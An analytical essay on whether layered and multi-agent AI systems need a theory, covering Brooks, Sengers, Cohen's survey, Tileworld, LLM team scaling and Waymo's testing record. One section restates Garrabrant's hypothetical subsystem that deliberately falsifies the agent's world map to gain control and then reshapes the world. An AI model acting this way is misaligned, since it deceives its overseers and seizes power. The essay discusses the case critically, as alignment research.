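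### Learning by building

Rodney Brooks defended a more practical position. *Anti-Boxology* (Sengers 1998), a doctoral thesis on agent design, quotes a 1986 paper in which Brooks argues that researchers knew too little to divide an intelligent system into the right functional parts. A designer who started from a theory of those parts would probably choose the wrong ones, and might spend years on a component that had to be thrown away. Brooks proposed building a complete but very simple creature, getting it to work in the real world, and then adding one behaviour at a time. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks 1991) cites as evidence for this approach a series of mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

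Adding layers one at a time is more than trial and error. Each addition is a small experiment, because the designer can compare the same robot with and without the new layer. If the robot starts to avoid people once the layer is running, the designer has good reason to think the layer is responsible. Someone who assembled five finished layers at once would not have this comparison.

The experiment is limited, however, because a designer who adds five layers in order sees only five of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The order also affects which layer seems useful. Suppose that either of two layers can prevent collisions on its own. Whichever one the designer adds first will seem to have solved the problem, and the other will seem to do nothing. If the designer then removes the first layer because it is slow, the robot will still avoid collisions, which the earlier tests gave no reason to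 expect. Switching layers off one at a time would also mislead the designer, because each of the two would seem unnecessary while the other was running.

Brooks compared emergence to a rule of thumb and granted that there is "no a priori guarantee that this will always work", in a passage included in a historical review that shares the title of his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. He still expected careful design of the behaviours and their interactions to produce useful results often enough. By 1997 he was less confident. In another passage that Sengers quotes, he wonders whether everyone in the field has "missed some organizing principle of biological systems", since robots still did not behave in a lifelike way. This comes close to saying that a theory was missing, though Brooks was worried about what the robots could do, not whether anyone could explain them.

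Kirsh (1991), replying to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argues that there is a limit to what it can do without concepts. This argument about capability leaves the question of explanation open, because a creature with limited abilities can still be hard to explain.

Brooks can show that a robot's design is good enough for an office by running it there, but that doesn't show which features of the design or the office made it work. A designer can often find out with further experiments, but choosing which ones to run takes at least a rough idea of how the robot works. In practice, then, Brooks's method can do without a grand theory because designers keep inventing and correcting small, informal theories about pairs of layers.

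### Making sense to an observer

Sengers approached the problem from the observer's point of view. In 1992, a group of 13 researchers that Sengers worked with built a simulated world of small bouncing creatures called Woggles. Each behaviour, such as sleeping, dancing or fighting, worked well by itself, but when the group combined them, the creatures tried to fight and sleep at once. A creature startled out of sleep might move around for some time with its eyes still shut. Others kept switching between two behaviours without settling on either.

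With a deadline approaching, the group allowed only one major behaviour at a time and reset the most important parts of the body at every switch. This helped, but the problems kept coming back. Sengers concluded that these came from the way designers work. To build an artificial dog, a designer watches a dog, divides what it does into units such as eating and fetching, and programs each unit separately. A real dog's behaviour has no such clear boundaries, but they are visible in the artificial dog because its behaviour consists only of these units.

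Sengers's remedy was to treat an agent as a means of communication between its designer and an audience. The resulting program, the Expressivator, keeps track of what the agent has probably conveyed to the viewer and inserts transitions that show why the agent is changing from one behaviour to another. In Sengers's demonstration, a discarded lamp in a junkyard is reading a timetable of activities. When the clock reaches ten, the hour for exercise, the lamp notices a guard behind it and frantically starts exercising. A viewer who sees the lamp notice the guard can easily understand the change.

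For some agents, this is the kind of understanding that matters. Sengers gives the example of a person remotely controlling a semi-autonomous robot, who has to grasp quickly what it is doing. A formal proof about the robot's arbiter would be little help at that moment. Sengers accepts, though, that abrupt switching probably does no harm in a robot vacuum cleaner.

A story can be easy to follow and still be false. If the designers of Ferguson's car had given it headlights that turned towards whatever it was avoiding, a viewer would have found both versions of the car easy to understand until one of them hit the obstacle. For the display to explain anything, it has to depend on what actually made the agent switch. Sengers's design partly meets this requirement, because its behaviours share information about one another and the transitions are part of how the program moves between them. The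 design can therefore accurately show why the agent made a particular switch, but not what it would do in other circumstances.

It is also unclear how well viewers understood the lamp. Sengers planned a user study, but it never took place, according to the thesis acknowledgements.

### Parts that work against one another

So far the parts of the agent have been fairly simple. The reactive layer of Ferguson's car often overrules the planner, but only as a side effect of applying the same rules every time, so an explanation of its behavior should keep holding. We could no longer safely assume this if a part could search for new ways to reach its own goal.

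Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a mathematical account of what agents are, take this possibility seriously. In *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, Garrabrant and Demski distinguish the engineering problem of building a robot that learns from the problem of working out what it means to build one. In the section on subsystems, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also published, they point out that intelligence has to consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent. An agent may then face adversaries inside itself as well as outside. They use the term "subsystem alignment" for preventing an agent's parts from working at cross purposes.

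Garrabrant described an extreme case in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*. Imagine a very capable part whose only goal is to make the agent's map of the world accurate. It might do this as follows:

1. It makes the map slightly wrong on purpose, in a way that leads the rest of the agent to give it more control.
2. It uses that control to change the world instead of the map.
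3. It removes whatever is hard to predict, since an empty world is easy to map.

This suggests an argument for having a theory before building powerful agents of this kind. The designer would see an accurate map in every early run and could explain each run correctly. But the designer would have no warning from these explanations, because the part behaves differently only once it can gain by doing so. A theory of when parts with different goals remain compatible would not depend on having seen the failure first.

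The case is hypothetical, and Garrabrant called it "pretty unrealistic". He expected a badly designed system to go wrong in a random direction instead, and thought researchers would have to understand much more before they could build a system that failed in this way.

Critics in the same discussion questioned whether the parts need to be dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a part can have a goal limited to a short time, a few permitted actions or familiar strategies. For example, when Shah writes an essay, he tries to write a good one without treating it as the only thing that matters. A commenter called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, argued that engineers already deal with parts whose measured goals differ from what people want, and that they do so by limiting what each part can do. One of nostalgebraist's models only selects which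 items to show to users, and nostalgebraist thought little could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it.

David Manheim replied that the problem does not depend on how clever the part is. It arises whenever the designer cannot give a part the whole goal. For example, a part of a driverless car designed only to learn the truth might try to find out how badly a collision at 35 miles per hour hurts a pedestrian. Ferguson's kerb rule supports Manheim, since it is about as simple as a part can be, yet it still conflicts with the deadline.

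But a narrower form of nostalgebraist's argument still holds. Limits on outputs work well when every permitted output is harmless, as may be true of a choice among ordinary items on a screen. A planner that drives a car must be able to issue commands that would be fatal at the wrong moment, so its designer needs a way to tell safe commands from unsafe ones, as in the Simplex architecture. That requires some theory, but it can be a theory of braking distances rather than a general theory of agents.

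### Parts that nobody can explain

Many agents now consist of several language models, or several copies of one model. One might plan, another might search or write code, and a third might check the result. They exchange messages in ordinary language, so a failed run leaves a trace that anyone can read. This should make the trace more useful than it was for Ferguson's car.

Finding the cause of a failure in such a record has proved difficult. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure records from 127 such systems. People identified the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models given the same task identified the responsible component in at most 53.5 per cent of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2 per cent. Those models date from 2025 or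 earlier, and current ones may well do better, but better models would not remove the difficulties in the definition.

Suppose an airline's planner fails to check whether a passenger has already flown part of a journey, and a reviewing model approves the faulty plan. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the wrongful cancellation. Under the definition, the planner is responsible because its mistake came first, but this rule is a convention for assigning blame rather than a finding about causes. The airline might do better to improve the reviewer, which could also catch other omissions.

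Chance also makes failures harder to explain. When Ferguson repeated a scene with the same settings and inputs, the car did the same thing. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so a repeated run can end differently even if nothing changes. Suppose an engineer restarts a failed run ten times from just after a suspicious step, and it succeeds four times. With the step corrected, it succeeds seven times out of ten. The correction seems to help, though with so few runs the difference could easily be luck. Even if the difference is real, no single step decided the original failure, because the run could have succeeded with the mistake left in.

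A trace of Ferguson's car also leads to a rule in the program that explains why the car turned: an obstacle was less than a metre away. A trace of the airline's system shows where the planner left out a check, but not why. The engineer can ask the model for its reason, but the answer is only more text from the same model and may have little to do with what caused the omission.

That can still be enough to repair the system. The engineer can add a program that blocks any cancellation without the check, as in SOTERIA, and never find out why the planner skipped it. With several hundred runs, the engineer might also discover that the planner skips the check mostly when the customer's message is long. The pattern would be real, but without knowing what causes it, the engineer could not say whether the next version of the model would share it.

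## Whether results carry over to other agents and settings

The same doubt applies to Ferguson's experiments. Looking three timeslices ahead kept the car from hitting a wall, but it may not suit a car with a different planner or a robot in a warehouse. Ferguson left generalisation out of the thesis, along with prediction and explanation, and called for more experiments before anyone made strong claims about where the architecture applies.

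Ferguson didn't claim that the cars were better than other agents either. Published accounts of other architectures rarely described their tasks in enough detail for a fair comparison, and researchers had not agreed on common test tasks. Some performance measures also made sense for only one architecture. For instance, one group counted how many behaviours its agents communicated to each other, which would mean little for a car that can only signal before it turns.

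The 1995 argument was that results obtained without a theory would be hard to generalise or to reproduce in other domains. The question here is whether someone with a different program and task can learn anything from Ferguson's runs, which are easy to repeat on Ferguson's own program.

### What 150 papers reported

The three tasks that Ferguson left out come from a research method proposed in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991). Cohen proposed the method after examining the papers from this leading conference, held the year before. One person read them, excluded ten that he did not understand or that did not fit the scheme, and filled in a form with 19 fields for each of the other 150. Some fields recorded a paper's purpose, such as proving theorems about a formal model, analysing an algorithm or presenting a complete system. Others recorded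 its evidence, including what kind of example it gave, whether the program had run on more than one example, and whether the paper made a prediction or reported a negative result. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have filled in the forms the same way, so small differences in the counts mean little.

All but one of the papers fell into two groups with little overlap. Model-centred papers dealt with formal models and algorithms, and system-centred papers dealt with whole systems. Eight papers did both.

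| | Model-centred | System-centred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 104 | 37 | 8 |
| Analysed their own contribution | 79% | 43% | 6 of 8 |
| Made a prediction, followed up a result, or reported an unexpected or negative one | 22% | 11% | 5 of 8 |

The percentages for analysis use slightly different groupings. Cohen did not count calculations of worst-case running time as predictions, because they don't show how often the worst case occurs.

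About three quarters of the model-centred papers gave either no example or an abstract puzzle, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. System-centred papers dealt with more realistic tasks, but 41 per cent of them described only a single example. Cohen argues that demonstrating a behaviour proves only that a system can produce it, which nobody had denied. A demonstration does not show why the system works, when it will fail, or whether its builders have learned enough to do it again.

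These numbers only partly support the 1995 argument. They show that papers about systems seldom contained models or made predictions, but not that the results failed to carry over, because hardly anyone had tested that. Only four of the 150 papers reported a negative result.

Cohen's remedy was for the same researchers to build both models and systems. They would study the agent's environment, model how the environment and the design affect behaviour, design the system, predict what it will do, test the predictions, explain any surprises, and extend the model to similar systems. The model can be rough and cover only part of the agent. Cohen accepts that behaviour arising from many interacting parts is hard to predict, but argues that modelling one critical part, such as a bottleneck, may be enough to predict the agent's broad behaviour. The two inequalities for Ferguson's forecast horizon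 are a model of this kind.

One of Cohen's examples shows how far such a model can reach. Steven Minton and colleagues studied a program that repairs a faulty schedule one item at a time, always choosing the value that conflicts with the fewest other items. They calculated that the probability of a wrong choice is at most

(k − 1)e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

where k is the number of values an item can take, c is the number of other items that constrain it, p is the chance that a wrong value conflicts with any one of them, and d is the number of items that are still wrong. Take k = 4, c = 50 and p = 0.5. With 5 items wrong, the limit is less than one in a million. With 15 wrong it is 5.5 per cent, and with 20 wrong it exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. The formula therefore predicts that the program will do well on schedules that are already nearly right, whatever they are schedules of. Minton's group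 used the analysis in a program for planning space shuttle payloads. The program has no competing layers, though, so the example shows what generality looks like rather than that layered agents can have it.

A designer, unlike a physicist, can also change a system to fit a model. Cohen's group built Phoenix, in which simulated bulldozers fight forest fires. Their model predicted which order of solving problems would be most efficient, and the prediction failed in one of four experimental conditions. They traced the failure to an assumption about how the agents worked. Cohen concluded that they should change the agents to make the assumption true, since revising the model would only describe a bad design precisely.

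### A law from a very small world

Another way to get general results is to run many experiments in a simple world and look for regularities. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built the Tileworld for this purpose in 1990. It is a grid on which a simulated robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette regarded it as a rough abstraction of a robot making deliveries around an office.

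Pollack and Ringuette used it to test a filter that stops the robot from considering options that conflict with what it already intends to do. According to Cohen, the filter's drawbacks outweighed its benefits in every condition they tried, but the ratio of benefits to drawbacks improved as the world changed faster. They reasoned that the filter might be worth having in a robot that deliberated more slowly and more accurately, because it would save such a robot more time. This prediction about a different agent came from an experiment and a rough idea of why the filter helps.

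In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider its plans. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one keeps stopping to reconsider. As Wooldridge summarises the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they dropped hopeless plans and took up new opportunities.

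This looks like a law that designers could apply elsewhere. A simplified calculation helps to show when they can. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes p units. The bold agent plans once, so it needs 10 + p units to reach the hole, and it discovers only on arrival whether the hole is still there. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 10 + 10p units, but it notices at once if the hole disappears and heads for another. If holes disappear at random at a rate of λ per unit of time, the average number of holes each agent fills per unit of time is:

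- bold: e^(−λ(10 + p)) / (10 + p)
- cautious: λ / (e^(λ(10 + 10p)) − 1)

The table gives the results per 100 units of time.

| Time to make a plan | Average life of a hole | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

With quick planning, the bold agent wins in the slow world and the cautious one in the fast world, as in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. With slower planning, the bold agent wins at every rate of change, because the cautious agent takes so long to reach each hole that more holes disappear before it arrives. Someone who applied the law to a robot with a slow planner could therefore choose the wrong agent. The calculation leaves out much of the Tileworld, including new holes that appear close by, which would favour the cautious agent. But unlike the bare result that caution suits fast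 worlds, it shows what a designer has to check before using the law.

In a joint 1993 article, Steve Hanks, Pollack and Cohen disagreed about how much researchers can learn from test worlds for agents. Hanks, the most sceptical, argued that when researchers simplify a world to gain control over it, they may remove the difficulties that matter in real tasks, so a finding may be true only of the simulator. Pollack and Cohen thought small worlds were worth using because they let an experimenter change one factor at a time, which is rarely possible in an office or a factory. The experimenter can then test the resulting hypothesis somewhere more realistic.

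In the survey, Cohen had already conceded part of Hanks's point. Some researchers hoped results would become comparable if everyone used the same simulator. Cohen replied that other sciences value results that hold up in different laboratories, so sharing one laboratory would avoid the problem instead of solving it. He also expected standard test tasks to produce more demonstrations, not more hypotheses.

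The results for the bold and cautious agents suggest that both sides were partly right. The Tileworld experiments produced a hypothesis worth testing elsewhere, but they don't guarantee that planning time and the rate of change will matter in the same way for a delivery robot. With a model of why the result holds, one can check whether it applies to the robot by measuring a few quantities.

### Carrying over designs instead of results

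In *Architectures and Idioms* (2001), Joanna Bryson and Lynn Andrea Stein noted that new architectures often contain good ideas, but that a group with an established project can rarely justify switching just to get one of them. They therefore asked researchers to restate each new idea as an idiom, a standard way of doing a common job, within one or more architectures that people already use.

Their main example is the basic reactive plan, a list of steps in order of priority, each with a condition. A plan of this kind for a robot that delivers a parcel might be:

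1. If the parcel is at its address, the job is finished.
2. If the robot is holding the parcel at the address, put it down.
3. If the robot is holding the parcel, go to the address.
4. Otherwise, fetch the parcel.

On every cycle the robot carries out the first step whose condition holds. If someone hands it the parcel, it skips the fetching, and if it drops the parcel on the way, it goes back for it. A fixed sequence of actions would fail in both cases. Bryson and Stein found that several influential architectures use this idiom and that others make it difficult to express.

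This kind of generality is real and needs no formal theory. An engineer can copy the list into a new robot and understand why it copes with interruptions. But copying the design doesn't guarantee that it will work. The rock-collecting robot's rules have much the same form, and they succeed only if the robot stops detecting samples once it has delivered them. Anyone who reuses an idiom needs to know such conditions, and working them out takes at least an informal account of how the idiom works.

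Cohen's survey describes a similar process. A successful system may inspire dozens of imitations, until someone writes a paper stating in general terms what they all do. One such paper recast many planning programs as forms of search. Cohen complained that such papers were rare.

### Predicting which team of language models will do best

Designers of language-model agents face the same problem today. They can use one model for a task or divide the task among several, and there are many ways to organise the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for an equation that would predict the best arrangement. They compared a single model with four kinds of team:

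- independent: the members work separately, and the system simply joins their answers together;
- centralised: a coordinator assigns the work and checks it;
- decentralised: the members debate with one another;
- mixed: there is a coordinator, and the members can also talk to one another. (Kim and colleagues call this "hybrid", but it has nothing to do with combining reaction and deliberation.)

They ran each arrangement with nine models on four sets of tasks and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools and a matched computing budget, so differences in the results should mostly come from how the team was organised.

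| Tasks | Success rate of one model | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

The changes are relative to one model's success rate. Averaged over all results, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 per cent), but they did much better in finance and much worse in Minecraft.

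Kim and colleagues explain the contrast using records of individual runs. In finance, one team member can study company filings while another reads the news, and the coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single model looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A team splits this work among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, and uses much of its budget on messages about steps that needed no discussion. The explanation is informal, but a designer could apply it to a new task by asking whether parts of the work can be done independently.

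The equation is less convincing. It has 20 parameters and accounts for 37.3 per cent of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it. A version with four parameters, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of team members, accounts for 36.0 per cent. So the measurements of how teams coordinate, which are supposed to be the main advance, add hardly anything. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement a single value for each measurement, whatever the model or task, so the measurements contain little information beyond which arrangement was used. The simpler versions also score better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

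The study's best-known result is that its equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. The held-out configurations are new combinations of models and arrangements on familiar tasks. For example, when the equation is used to choose an arrangement for one model on the finance tasks, the data used to fit it already include other models' results on those tasks. A tougher test would compare the equation with reusing the arrangement that worked best for those other models. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set of tasks, they found success rates difficult to predict, so the 87 per cent doesn't show that the equation works on an unfamiliar kind of task.

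They also tested the equation on three newer models, using the web-browsing tasks. It wrongly chose the mixed team for all three. The debating team did best with one model, tied for best with another, and did worse than the centralised team with the third. Always choosing the debating team, which had the best average with the earlier models, would have been right for two of the three. The equation also gave identical predictions for the three models because they had the same general ability score, although their success rates when working alone ranged from 34 to 45 per cent.

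Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that teams stop helping once a single model succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. In the table, the best team fits this rule on all of the six sets of tasks except office work. But the gain on the command-line tasks is tiny and rests on only 20 tasks per configuration. The statistical support is also weaker than it seems, because the coefficient that expresses the rule, a smaller benefit from extra members when one model already does well, loses its significance in their strictest test (p = 0.105). The coefficient that remains significant in that test shows only that configurations do better on tasks where a single model does well.

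Even so, the study is much better than the papers Cohen surveyed. It varies one factor at a time, makes predictions that could fail, and reports when they do. Its failed predictions also support the 1995 argument more directly than the survey could, because the study tested whether the results carried over. The informal explanation about dividing up the work seems most likely to carry over, but no term in the equation measures it directly.

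No comparable study exists for the original question of how to combine reaction with deliberation. In the textbook chapter, Wooldridge called the problem of balancing them "essentially still open". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) reviewed ways to evaluate agents and found none that determines how much of a hybrid architecture is deliberative and how much is reactive. They recommended developing one, along with a measure of how much spare time an agent has for deliberation. For example, if a car has to respond every half second and its reactions take a tenth of a second, 80 per cent of its time is available for planning.

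Such a measure would help a designer rule out a planner that is too slow, but a single proportion could not identify the best design. Ferguson's two wall-following cars differed only in their sensing arcs, yet one crashed and the other did not. An evaluation of the architecture alone would give both cars the same score.

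## Whether testing can stand in for a theory

Running Ferguson's two cars would reveal the difference at once, because one of them crashes. This is the practical case for doing without a theory, since users don't need to know why an agent works if engineers have tested it enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years, relying on its record with patients, before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Testing also suits layered agents in one respect, because each test runs the layers and the arbiter together and can expose a harmful interaction that nobody had predicted. But it is hard to know how many tests are enough.

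### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability of N runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

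p ≈ 3/N

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an engineer who sees 3,000 clean runs can be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs, because a worse agent would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in N runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/N, so the engineer would need some 4,700 runs to draw the same conclusion. The rule is only an approximation, and with very few runs the limit has to be calculated exactly. The three outdoor runs of Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, taken by themselves, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

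A few thousand test runs are practical for much ordinary software. For systems such as flight controls, where one failure could kill hundreds of people, the target may be one failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the drop in failures as programmers fix faults, but this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version can compensate if another fails.

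The second shortcut depends on the versions failing independently. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 per cent of the first version's failures happen in conditions that also make the second fail, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Showing that the overlap is smaller than this would itself take an enormous number of tests.

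Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that engineers more often failed to demonstrate very high dependability than to achieve it, so a program may well be good enough without anyone being able to show it. This limit applies only to extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

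Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to do this. Showing that the cars are modestly better than human drivers would take even longer, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

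### Why the trials have to resemble use

The 275 million miles count as evidence only if later driving is like the test driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini's statement of this assumption, which is that the system and the way people use it both stay the same.

Suppose an engineer drives Ferguson's car, with a forecast horizon of 3, towards 3,000 different walls, and it always stops in time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate at walls. But if one trip in ten passes a traffic light that is about to turn green, the car will stop needlessly on about 10 per cent of trips. Testing it on another million walls would not reveal this. Driving it towards the same wall 3,000 times would be even less useful, because Ferguson's cars repeat their behaviour exactly, so the runs would amount to one trial.

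Changes to the agent cause a similar problem. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks would cover only 20 million miles with each version. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the rate Kalra and Paddock started from. An engineer who adds up the miles from all versions has to assume that no new version is worse than the earlier ones, which the tests were supposed to establish.

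### How Waymo's cars combine fast and slow parts

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars have driven far more test miles than any robot discussed so far. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Think Fast and Think Slow" architecture. The fast part, a sensor fusion encoder, combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to identify objects. The slow part, a vision-language model, is a network trained on images and text that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead but the lane past it is free, the slow part can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

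Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the system is divided because vision-language models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also calls it a hybrid system.

Waymo's driver combines fast and slow subsystems, but they don't compete as Ferguson's layers do. Both send their output to a single decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Neither proposes commands of its own, so the narrow complaint of 1995 doesn't apply, and Waymo's record can't show whether testing is enough for layers that compete on equal terms. The record is still useful evidence about testing in general, because the decoder is a large trained network whose behaviour nobody can derive from a theory.

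A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that Waymo describes the layer as based on AI and offers no proof that it is correct. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but the decoder that generates the paths also supplies signals for checking them. The decoder and the validation layer could therefore make the same mistake, a concern Butler and Finelli had about separately written programs.

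Waymo evidently doesn't think road testing makes such a layer unnecessary. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a company representative says that purely end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its current scale. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since several competitors are building such networks.

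### City streets and closed freeways

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
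| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The comparison of all injury crashes includes a correction for the roughly 32 per cent that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison also shows a reduction of 82 per cent, with no such correction.

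Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes overall. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 through 2024, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's analysis, which covers a longer period and counts injury crashes, shows 84 per cent fewer there.

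This is strong evidence that the cars have injured far fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The miles come from many versions of the software, and the cars can get help from a person in unusual situations. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

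Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, records that in April 2026 six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones, and that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

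The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere.

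Waymo says the recent California construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. We can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. So the suspension doesn't show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, and it doesn't contradict the record on city streets.

It does show how little that record could establish about freeway closures. Counting cars or miles can also mislead. The seven cars ran the same software and made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, so they were closer to one failed trial than to seven. To be 95 per cent confident that the repaired cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures, varied in layout, lighting and traffic, without entering any. Miles of open freeway would not count towards that number.

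Waymo's July filing on the spring incidents gives a cause that Ferguson would have recognised. The cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, avoiding the other hazard may have been sensible in itself, but the cars wrongly ranked it above staying out of the closed lane. Waymo's remedy therefore changed both the cars' priorities and their recognition of construction zones.

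*10 AI Lessons* uses a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that Waymo's slow subsystem, a vision-language model, helps to interpret. Three months later, in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they did not always stay stopped for such signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fault may lie in another part of the system, but including a part suited to a task doesn't guarantee that the car performs it.

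Simulation can supply many more trials, and Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles. The company warns that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react when the simulated car brakes or swerves. Its simulator therefore has to model how other drivers respond. A simulated road closure is useful evidence only if the model reproduces whatever makes the car enter a real one, so simulation reduces the need for a theory of the agent but creates a need for a theory of its surroundings.

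### Proofs depend on assumptions too

Supporters of testing can reply that a theory has the same problem. According to the proof for Jäger and colleagues' robot, looking one step ahead would be enough, but the physical robot strayed more than 11 metres from its path. A proof that a car can stop in time assumes a certain grip on the road, so it doesn't apply on ice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, observe that engineers can rarely be certain of any claim about safety.

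The reply is correct. Suppose engineers have proved that a car never fails if certain assumptions hold, and they are justifiably 99.9 per cent confident in those assumptions. If the assumptions are false, the car might fail on every trip. The proof alone therefore shows only that the probability of failure is at most 0.1 per cent, the same limit that 3,000 runs without a failure provide.

Proof and testing together achieve much more than either does alone, because the tests quickly rule out a car that fails on every trip. If the assumptions are false and the car fails at a rate q, the probability that it completes 3,000 clean runs and then fails on the next is q(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. This probability peaks at about 0.00012, when q is about 1 in 3,000. Multiplying by the 0.1 per cent chance that the assumptions are false gives at most roughly one in eight million. The result holds only if the trials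 resemble use. It would not apply to a car approaching a row of cones if neither the proof nor the trials covered such rows.

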